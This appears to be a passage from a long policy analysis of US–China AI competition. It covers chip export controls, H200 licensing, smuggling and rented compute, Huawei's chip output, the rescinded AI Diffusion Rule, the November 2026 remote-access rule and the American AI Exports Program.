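China already has some of the other things the laboratories would need if they got those chips. It has the researchers, and VandeHei cites a forecast that it will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. It would still have to build large clusters and learn to run them well, which usually takes at least a year. That would be too slow to match a rival whose takeoff had already begun.

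### Evidence that would settle it

Whether China is racing for AGI matters little to people who think diffusion is what counts, because China is trying to spread AI through its economy either way. It matters far more to people who expect AGI to bring a decisive advantage, because they need to know how quickly China could change course.

The best test of whether China is racing for AGI is whether it uses a larger share of its computing power to train frontier models when its supply grows. The share is better evidence than the total, which can rise without any change in priorities. Suppose China has a million advanced chips and uses 20 per cent of them to train frontier models. If its supply doubles and the share stays the same, the number of chips used for training rises from 200,000 to 400,000. If the share also rises to 50 per cent, the number rises to a million, which would suggest that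 scarcity had been holding the laboratories back.

How China uses its chips today does not settle whether it is racing for AGI. The city of Beijing planned to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing power in the second half of 2026, according to *China, long seen as the world's factory* (Deng, 2026). If the city counts in the usual way, that is roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its stated aim is a "token economy". Tokens are small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies charge customers by the token, so the city seems to want the chips mainly for running models. But that would fit both explanations, because running models is also easier than training them when the best chips are scarce.

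China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H20 chips is also ambiguous evidence. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, which introduces a podcast interview with Ng's colleague Brian Tse, counts it as a sign that China isn't racing. But the H20 was a weakened chip, better suited to running models than to training them, and a government planning a long race might refuse it to help Huawei sell its own chips. China's response to the more powerful H200 is better evidence, though a wish to help Huawei could have influenced that too.

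Other signs would be easier for outsiders to see. The government might approve an ultra-large cluster and reserve it for one laboratory for months, or its national AI fund might invest tens of billions of yuan instead of one billion. The government might also set a deadline for AGI in an annual work report. Chinese laboratories might stop publishing their methods and releasing their best models to protect a decisive lead, but this would be weak evidence by itself, because Alibaba or Zhipu could also close its models to make more money.

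A secret project could avoid most of these signs. It would still need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide, but foreign governments might notice the data centre well before they knew what it was for.

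## What chip controls on China do under each belief

Whatever China intends, its supply of advanced chips limits what it can do. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most capable AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs. The restrictions slow both the training of new models and the use of existing ones, though to different degrees, and they will probably stop working eventually. Someone who expects AGI within a few years can therefore value them highly, while someone who expects AI to spread through the economy over decades may doubt that they are worthwhile.

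### What a country loses with fewer chips

A country with fewer chips has less computing power to train its models, so they are worse. In a hypothetical example from Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent, and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent.

A country with fewer chips also can't run as many experiments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that clever algorithms can't replace chips because researchers need chips to discover them. In the growth model described earlier, with λ at 0.75 and AI doing the research, a country with a fifth of the leader's chips and equally good software progresses about 30 per cent as fast as the leader.

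Running a model also takes computing power, so when a country is short of chips, its firms have to pay more for AI, use less of it or settle for weaker models. This slows diffusion, whereas smaller training runs and fewer experiments affect the frontier lead.

More efficient training doesn't end the shortage. Amodei says that when someone finds a way to train a given model for half the cost, companies usually spend as much as before and train a better model. He therefore didn't see DeepSeek's cheap models of early 2025 as a reason to relax the controls.

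### An example with 100 units

Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power to use this year. It spends 20 on its largest training run and has 80 left for experiments and users. The follower has 20 units in all.

The follower could match the leader's run, but it would have nothing left for anything else. It could also wait for training to get cheaper. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that costs 20 units today would cost about 8 in eight months and 4 in 14 months. Distillation could lower the cost sooner.

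| What the follower does | Total units | Spent on the run | Left for experiments and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the run now | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Copies the result after 8 months | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Copies the result after 14 months | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Buys 20 more units and matches the run now | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Buys 20 more units and copies after 14 months | 40 | 4 | 36 |

If the leader sells the follower another 20 units, the follower can keep up at the frontier and still run AI for its hospitals and factories. That is a disaster to someone who expects a decisive advantage. Someone who believes in diffusion will be more interested in the follower that copies. After the sale, that follower has 36 units left instead of 16, still far fewer than the leader's 80, and the leader has earned money from the chips.

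Chip controls are much less effective against copying. If they cut the follower's total to 10 units, it could not match the leader's run, but it could still copy the result using 4 units and have 6 left. A government that wants a long lead at the frontier therefore has to stop distillation and theft as well.

Amodei writes that he wants to deny China military dominance, not the medical and economic benefits of AI. But hospitals run AI on the same kinds of chips that developers use to train it, so the controls reduce both medical use and training.

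### From the first controls to the H200

The October 2022 rules covered chips that combined fast calculation with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links, and the US government banned sales of that to China too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's calculating speed but slightly faster memory.

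The H20 was poor for training models, which is mostly calculation, but good for serving users, which depends more on how quickly a chip can read the model from memory. Laboratories increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts huge numbers of problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of that work consists of running the model, so the H20 helps at the frontier too. Allowing sales of the chip, which Amodei wanted banned, is therefore a less sensible compromise than it looks for a government that worries only about the frontier.

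In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell H20 chips to China, which in practice stopped the sales. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences. John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on China, objected that the H20 had "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, according to the technology site Wccftech. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

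In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, that it would consider licences case by case for the H200 and similar chips, such as AMD's MI325X. Buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* adds that China may import at most half as many chips as are sold in the United States, and the US government takes up to 25 per cent of the revenue.

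But later that month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licences for such exports (Roll Call, 2026). The bill would also let Congress block individual sales, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). David Sacks opposed the bill and endorsed a post saying that it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China" (ArcaMax).

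BIS approved licences to export 879,868 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

Perhaps few of these chips have arrived. The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Chinese companies also need their own government's permission to buy H200s, and remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the spring, cited by Asia Society, suggested that Nvidia had sold none. In early December 2026, American companies could sell H200s to China with a licence, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.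 Nobody outside the companies and governments involved knew how many H200s had been delivered.

### The case for denial

In January 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might make that lead last. Amodei concluded that only well-enforced controls could keep millions of chips out of China.

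Anthropic's May 2026 paper moves the date to 2028 and sets a target lead of 12 to 24 months, which it estimates the United States could secure by tightening the chip controls and stopping distillation. At tenfold growth a year, a 24-month lead would give the leader 100 times the follower's capability, compared with 4.6 times for an eight-month lead.

The paper also uses reasoning from the other belief. It says that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and that China could make up for slightly worse models by using them more widely. Since running models takes chips, Anthropic sees denying China chips as a way to slow Chinese adoption too.

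An obvious objection to the controls is that after four years, Chinese models are still only seven or eight months behind American ones. Amodei answered an earlier version of this objection. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. He guessed that this was a third to a half as many as the large American AI companies had. Some were H800s, which DeepSeek had probably bought before they were banned, and others were H20s, which were still legal. Amodei thought this mixture showed that the controls were working, because without them DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. He expected the gap in chips to grow much larger with the next generation of data centres.

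That was a reasonable answer in early 2025, but it has become less convincing. Nearly two years later, there is only weak evidence that the gap between models is growing, such as the late-November estimate of up to nine months. Anthropic blames smuggling, rented chips and distillation for this. Still, the chip shortage seems real. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge", and says the heads of leading Chinese laboratories worry about falling further behind without them.

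### Smuggled and rented chips

Amodei didn't expect the controls to stop all smuggling. He thought smugglers could hide a $1 billion trade but would struggle to hide a $10 billion one, and that a million chips might be physically hard to move.

The largest known case is consistent with this. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. At $40,000 per advanced chip, and ignoring the cost of the rest of each server, that is at most about 62,500 chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) says that Nvidia's best chips still reach China through smuggling, "albeit in modest quantities". But nobody can count the shipments that investigators missed, so the true total could be much higher.

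Even modest smuggling can matter at the frontier. A shipment of 62,500 chips is more than DeepSeek's entire reported stock in early 2025, so one successful operation could equip a leading laboratory. The same chips would do little to spread AI use across a country of 1.4 billion people.

The best-known allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought chips from Nvidia. American investigators suspect it of routing large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies.

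No public finding shows that Megaspeed broke the law. Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports a criminal investigation by the Commerce and Justice Departments. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that the Justice Department hasn't confirmed one and that no charges are public. Singapore's investigators questioned the former executive last year and did not find enough evidence to charge her. They are still investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers, and whether servers sent to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says Megaspeed's chips never entered Singapore and that the company routed them through it to other countries.

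Huang used to say with confidence that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). In December he told House investigators that some had ended up there. His defence, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026), was that Nvidia did not know. Whatever happened at Megaspeed, Nvidia could not reliably say where its chips were. It now says it will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies their chips' location.

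Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on such chips in South-East Asian data centres. When Anthropic's paper came out, American export law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. A November 2026 rule addresses such use. At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, complained about reports that Chinese developers were using chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

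A rented chip in Malaysia can train a model as well as one in Shanghai, so rentals weaken the controls at the frontier. But Washington could press the owner of a Malaysian data centre to cut off a Chinese customer within days, while a chip in Shanghai will keep working for years. That difference could be very important if takeoff began suddenly.

### How many chips Huawei can make

If China could make enough good chips itself, it would matter little whether America sold it chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, made 800,000 of them in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million, and that it will make 1.5 million in 2026 to Nvidia's 5.9 million. The 2025 figure is four times the maximum that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS gave Congress that June, so official estimates of Chinese production deserve some caution.

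The gap is much wider in computing power. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much. This comparison probably overstates Huawei's position because Nvidia's better software gets more out of each chip.

The main limit on Huawei's chip output is its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Processors are less of a constraint, because the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them for Huawei, would soon be able to make enough. By Epoch AI's estimates, about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. If it also smuggled ten times as much HBM as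 China could supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Huawei's chips are improving, but Nvidia's are improving faster. Huawei plans to release two versions of its next chip in 2027 and says each generation will double the power of the last, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets* (2026). Epoch AI still expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from about 7 times to about 17.5 times next year. Controls on chipmaking machines prevent SMIC from making transistors as small as those in Nvidia's chips. Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip built this way won't arrive until 2030.

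By these figures, the H200 decision was large. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so if every licensed chip arrived, China would gain about as much computing power as Huawei makes in all of 2026. The 3.4 million chips companies requested would provide nearly four times Huawei's output. The H200 is about twice as fast as Huawei's best chip, which Chinese laboratories would otherwise use. The administration defends the sales by saying that the chips are generations behind the latest technology, which is true when they are compared with the rest of Nvidia's range.

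### The case for selling

Sacks and Huang argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei. Programmers who learn Nvidia's software tend to keep buying its chips, whereas a ban pushes them to learn Huawei's software. Huang told investors last year, "Shielding Chinese chip makers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad". He also complained that a $50 billion market was effectively closed to American companies.

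If AI is like electricity, this is a serious argument. The country whose chips and software the world uses would earn income from them for decades, and Huawei could use a protected home market to pay for its expansion abroad.

The claim about Huawei's revenue is currently weaker than it looks, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. If Tencent bought H200s instead, Huawei could sell its chips to another customer. But competition would still affect Huawei's prices. Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 per cent and blamed scarce components, but it could hardly have charged so much if its customers had been free to buy from Nvidia.

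Selling American chips to China might even help Huawei abroad. Anthropic describes a scenario in which China meets its own needs with American chips and exports the Huawei chips this frees up. Huawei is already looking at markets in Malaysia and Egypt, but the chip shortage in China is one reason for it to export less.

The evidence on China's dependence on Nvidia chips is mixed. After four years of controls, Chinese labs such as DeepSeek still train mostly on them, so a ban doesn't quickly end dependence. But DeepSeek also plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. Running models suits Chinese chips better than training does, since Huawei's newest chip may move as much data to and from memory per dollar as Nvidia's, although it calculates far more slowly. The controls therefore probably hold back the training of Chinese models more than their use, though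 the overall shortage of chips affects both.

China will also depend on American chips only if Beijing allows it. The Chinese government limits purchases of H200s and pushes labs to adapt their models to domestic chips, because it doesn't want to rely on a supplier that Washington can cut off. The companies asking for 3.4 million chips clearly want to buy more, but their government can refuse for as long as it thinks self-sufficiency is worth the delay.

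### When the controls are worth most

The controls reduce China's computing power now, but they also give Chinese companies a strong reason to build and buy alternatives, as Jeffrey Ding points out in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He argues that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the benefits of the controls shrink and the risk that they speed up China's chip industry grows. He adds that tighter controls make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, especially if an agreement would rely on chips that verify what each country is doing.

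Suppose Huawei's output is 4 per cent of Nvidia's today. Suppose also that this percentage grows by half each year if the United States sells chips to China, and doubles each year if it refuses, because Huawei then gets more customers and money. After two years, the percentage is 9 with sales and 16 without. Nvidia is far ahead either way, so someone who expects AGI by then loses little by refusing to sell. After five years, the figures are 30 per cent and 128 per cent, so someone who cares about the following decades has a good reason to regret the ban.

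The growth rates are invented, and Epoch AI forecasts much slower growth. The example also assumes that Huawei lacks money and customers, but its actual limits are memory and chipmaking machines. A government can allow sales of finished chips while blocking sales of the machines, or block both. Anthropic points out that China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before the controls, so the controls can't be the only cause of its progress. If Epoch AI is right, withholding chips will keep working until about 2030, provided the United States also keeps the machines and memory out of China.

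Denial is therefore most useful to someone who expects AGI before then and thinks a lead of a year or two would be decisive. It is less useful to someone who expects gradual diffusion, because Chinese firms may adopt AI more slowly for a few years but will have decades to catch up. Meanwhile, American companies lose sales and China has more reason to build a complete chip industry of its own.

Ding is right that the case for denying China chips depends on when AGI arrives. If it does not arrive until the 2030s, Huawei may already have found a way around the controls. Ding mocks Anthropic because its date for very powerful AI moved from 2026 or 2027 to 2028 in little more than a year, but the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research makes a date around 2028 more plausible than his comparison with electricity suggests.

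## The AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to cap how many chips friendly countries could buy, which the chip controls on China had not done. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January (90 FR 4544) and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions and quotas that depended on the buyer. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it issued a different rule, aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

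### Three groups of countries

The top group consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). Companies from these countries could generally buy chips without a licence once they had promised not to pass them on to outsiders or to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model.

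The bottom group was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* lists 22 of these, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule did not change the strict limits on selling chips to them.

Every other country was in the middle group, including Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Brazil and the remaining 17 members of the European Union, such as Poland. Where a company had its headquarters also mattered, so an Indian firm that built a data centre in Germany would still have needed a licence.

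### What a middle-group country could have bought

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which depends on how many calculations a chip does per second and how precise they are. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of a little under 16,000. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) converts most of the limits into numbers of advanced chips, and the table does the same.

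| Route | Limit, in chips like the H100 |
|---|---|
| Small orders, with no licence | About 1,700 per buyer per year |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 for the whole country until the end of 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed a security agreement with the United States |
| Local data-centre operators with trusted status | 40,000 per company in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| American and allied operators with trusted status | 7 per cent of the company's worldwide AI computing power in any one country, and 25 per cent in all countries outside the top group |

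Only ordinary licences counted towards the national cap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, trusted operators had separate quotas and small orders did not count.

Suppose a middle-group government signed the agreement, and two local companies and two American cloud companies had trusted status there. Each American company owned the equivalent of two million H100s worldwide, so it could put 140,000 of them in this country. Another 20 universities and hospitals bought 1,700 chips each in a single year. The country could then have had, by 2027,

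100,000 + (2 × 320,000) + (2 × 140,000) + (20 × 1,700) = 1,054,000 chips

If its government had signed nothing and no company had earned trusted status, the same country would have had 84,000.

The caps were therefore partly a bargaining tool. Governments got more chips by bringing their export controls and security into line with America's, and companies got more by accepting close supervision. Trusted operators had to report their chips' locations twice a year and stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment. They also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and could not have windows in the core server areas.

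The national cap was 50,000 H100s for every country in the group, whatever its size. That is about 0.2 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. Without an agreement or trusted operators, India would have had one licensed chip for every 28,000 people and Iceland one for every eight. Anyone who thinks national power depends on how widely countries use AI would find it hard to defend giving both countries the same cap.

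### The limits on frontier training

A country outside the top group could not have hosted the most advanced training, even with a million chips. Trusted operators there could not train a closed model, meaning one whose weights its developer keeps private, using 10^26 or more calculations. 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would need about a month to do that many. Operators could still adapt such a model with a limited amount of extra training. American companies with trusted status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

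The rule also added an export control on model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model above the same threshold to another country, and BIS would normally have refused one for buyers based outside the top group. American and allied companies could have stored such weights in most middle-group countries if the data centre was secure enough. They would have had to put special restrictions on any connection fast enough to transfer a model's weights out within six months. For a model the size of Kimi K3, stored at one byte per parameter, a connection of only about 180 kilobytes a second would be fast enough.

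The control did not cover open-weight models, or closed models less capable than the best open one. The second exemption would have covered more models as open models improved. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026, so by then the control might have applied to only a few months' worth of new models.

BIS wanted to control where companies kept model weights and built the largest clusters, while letting most of the world use the models. Under the rule, a Polish hospital could still use the best American model over the internet.

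### Why the location of training would matter

BIS reasoned that any export of advanced models, or of the chips to make them, raises the risk of theft, even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally. But it also recognized that foreign companies need plenty of chips if AI is to benefit people everywhere, and that American developers may need to build large clusters abroad. It tried to reconcile these concerns by restricting only the frontier. It set the quotas for trusted local operators about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would require. It also argued that a delay would give people time to understand the risks of each generation before it spread.

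The White House fact sheet describes the aim as "keeping frontier training at home". That aim makes most sense to someone who expects the first country with AGI to gain a decisive advantage. If a single cluster might produce that AGI, the American government would want the cluster where American police and soldiers could guard it and no foreign government could seize it. A 12-month lag would also be valuable, because if capability grows tenfold a year, the follower would have a tenth of the leader's capability.

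BIS did not rely on that argument. It justified the rule mainly by the danger that advanced AI would help America's enemies with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, military planning and surveillance. Those dangers are good reasons to guard model weights and check who is buying chips, but weaker reasons to keep a Swiss or Polish company a year behind the frontier.

The rule also had a commercial aim. The fact sheet says it is essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", which sounds much like David Sacks's definition of victory as market share. Biden's officials thought the rule could serve both aims, because large quotas for trusted companies would spread American technology while the limits on training protected the lead. Their critics thought the limits would drive customers away.

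### Objections and replies

Nvidia criticised the rule on the day BIS announced it. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, complained that officials had drafted it in secret and that it would restrict technology already common in ordinary computers. He expected it to weaken America's position by pushing buyers towards other suppliers. Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling more chips, but others objected too. The European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to withdraw the rule, warning that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese substitutes.

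Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reports that Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, had defended the rule as a way to keep the most advanced AI away from foreign adversaries. The White House said that the vast majority of chip orders were small enough to need no licence and would go through faster than before. Anthropic also supported the rule, but wanted to lower the maximum size of licence-free orders because it feared that smugglers would use the exemption.

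The warning about Chinese substitutes was weak for the years the caps covered, because Huawei could not make enough chips for its customers at home. A Polish or Indian company that Nvidia refused would have had few other suppliers before the end of 2027. The warning was stronger for the following decade, since a government limited to 50,000 chips has good reason to look for a supplier that Washington does not control, even if finding one takes years.

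The diplomatic objection was harder to answer. Poland was a NATO ally that bought American weapons, yet it was in the same group as countries with no American alliance. The agreement that would have doubled its cap was a partial remedy, but Poland would have had to negotiate for access that Germany got automatically.

### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement staff not to apply the requirements due to take effect on 15 May, and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

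BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time. One warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. Another warned of the consequences of letting Chinese companies train and run AI models on American chips. The last described signs that a buyer might be diverting chips to China and explained how exporters could check.

The May announcement did not remove the rule from the regulations, although news reports often treat it as the rule's end. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the Code of Federal Regulations still contained one of the rule's main exemptions in August 2026. Exporters had to work out which parts they could ignore. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) reports that companies still needed a licence to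 send advanced chips to a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country in the bottom group, even if the chips were going elsewhere. That requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce the rule did not affect it.

It did not cover renting chips remotely, however. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to BIS's opinion, given in 2009 and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. A Malaysian company could therefore import chips legally and let a Chinese developer use them from Shanghai.

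### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Federal Register published it, though the public may comment until January. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, which concerns the company's dealings with Megaspeed. The scandal may have affected the timing, but officials had been working on the idea for longer. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported shortly beforehand that the measure could help the department answer its critics. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury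 and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. ("Super Intelligence" here means AI in general.)

Its most important part now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The data centre can be anywhere in the world, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restriction as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries themselves.

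Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions against evasion. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the licence requirement by splitting 2,000 chips among three linked buildings. The requirement also applies if an operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company. Operators that were already providing enough computing power to need a licence have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

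The threshold is far below the number of chips needed for frontier training. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to do the 10^26 calculations that defined an advanced model under the old rule. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. Those 7,000 chips would be useful for serving customers but awkward for training one large model.

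BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. It says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. That is reasonable if the danger is a Chinese model that can plan cyberattacks. But the chips that run a recommender can also train a chatbot, so the exception depends on someone checking how the chips are used. The exception also leaves Chinese companies free to profit from one of the most widespread uses of AI.

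A second part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert the chips. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. The commerce secretary can add countries, and BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

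The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. Factories already had to presume that certain advanced processors were AI chips that needed a licence, and designers now have fewer ways to prove otherwise. This matters because a Chinese company that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips might try to get the same computing power by designing its own chips and having them made in another country.

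The new rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the worldwide licence requirement, many of the exemptions and the control on weights. It keeps an exemption for chips that companies need for manufacturing, and the provision that applies American export law to advanced chips made anywhere in the world with American technology. The older licence requirements for certain other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, are also back in force.

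### How much of the old aim survives

The aim of keeping computing power from Chinese companies remains, and in one respect the new rule is stricter. The Biden administration wanted to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on foreign chips, but according to the White House fact sheet, they could still have access for ordinary uses such as banking. Its rule let trusted operators rent out chips for running models. Above the threshold, the new rule requires a licence for both training and running models, except recommenders, so it could slow Chinese companies' use of AI as well as their research. The effect depends on how many licences BIS grants, because the agency will decide case by case instead of normally refusing.

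Since the rescission, US export rules no longer aim to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies. Polish and Swiss companies can buy as many chips as they can afford and train any model they like. A company in the Gulf or Malaysia needs a licence to buy chips, but there is no national cap and no general ban on using them to train a frontier model. American companies may put more than half of their computing power abroad. They also no longer need a special licence to export the weights of their best models, although they still have a strong commercial reason to keep those weights secret.

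BIS has also given up a way to track where the chips are. Under the old rule, it would have counted licensed chips by country and received regular reports from trusted operators. The new rule relies much more on exporters and data centres to identify their customers, and a Chinese company can conceal its identity by using a subsidiary or a reseller. The five-country licence requirement restores some of this oversight where BIS thinks diversion is most likely.

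Rescinding the rule fits the view that China is the only serious rival and that other countries are mainly customers. Someone who holds that view and expects a decisive advantage could accept the change, especially if building in the Gulf gave American companies more computing power sooner. But rescinding the rule also removed protections that matter to anyone who fears that a foreign government could seize a cluster or steal the model inside it. A later administration could bring back caps on new sales, but by then some of the largest clusters might already be abroad.

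## The programme to export American AI systems

*The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) lists promoting American products as one of three priorities behind the rescinded rule. The Trump administration has given this priority much more weight. In July 2025 it published its AI Action Plan, along with an executive order on selling the American AI stack abroad as one package of chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. Supporters think countries that start with American AI will find it hard to switch.

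### From the Action Plan to the call for proposals

Under the Action Plan, the Commerce Department was to collect "full-stack AI export packages" from groups of companies (quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*). The State Department and several government lenders would then help close the deals. Executive Order 14320, signed on 23 July 2025, gave Commerce 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), commits the United States both to leading at the frontier and to getting American AI "adopted worldwide", so people with either belief about AI could support it.

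Commerce launched the programme in October 2025, as MeriTalk reported, but companies could not apply until April 2026. The detailed rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), issued by the part of Commerce that promotes exports. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team of companies that offers a whole stack without yet having a buyer. Its package must cover five layers:

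| Layer | Examples | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networks | At least 51 per cent US content by value, though Commerce can make exceptions |
| Data | Data pipelines and labelling | No companies controlled from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China |
| Models | AI models and systems | At least 51 per cent American ownership and control, with exceptions |
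| Security | Protection of the models and systems | As for data |
| Applications | Software for hospitals, farms, banks or government offices | As for data |

US content depends on where the manufacturing value comes from, so a chip that Nvidia designs in California and has made in Taiwan may have less US content than its brand suggests. Open-weight models face a looser rule than other models. A French open-weight model could be part of a package if an American company installs, secures and supports it, but Alibaba's Qwen could not.

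### How Commerce chooses and what it offers

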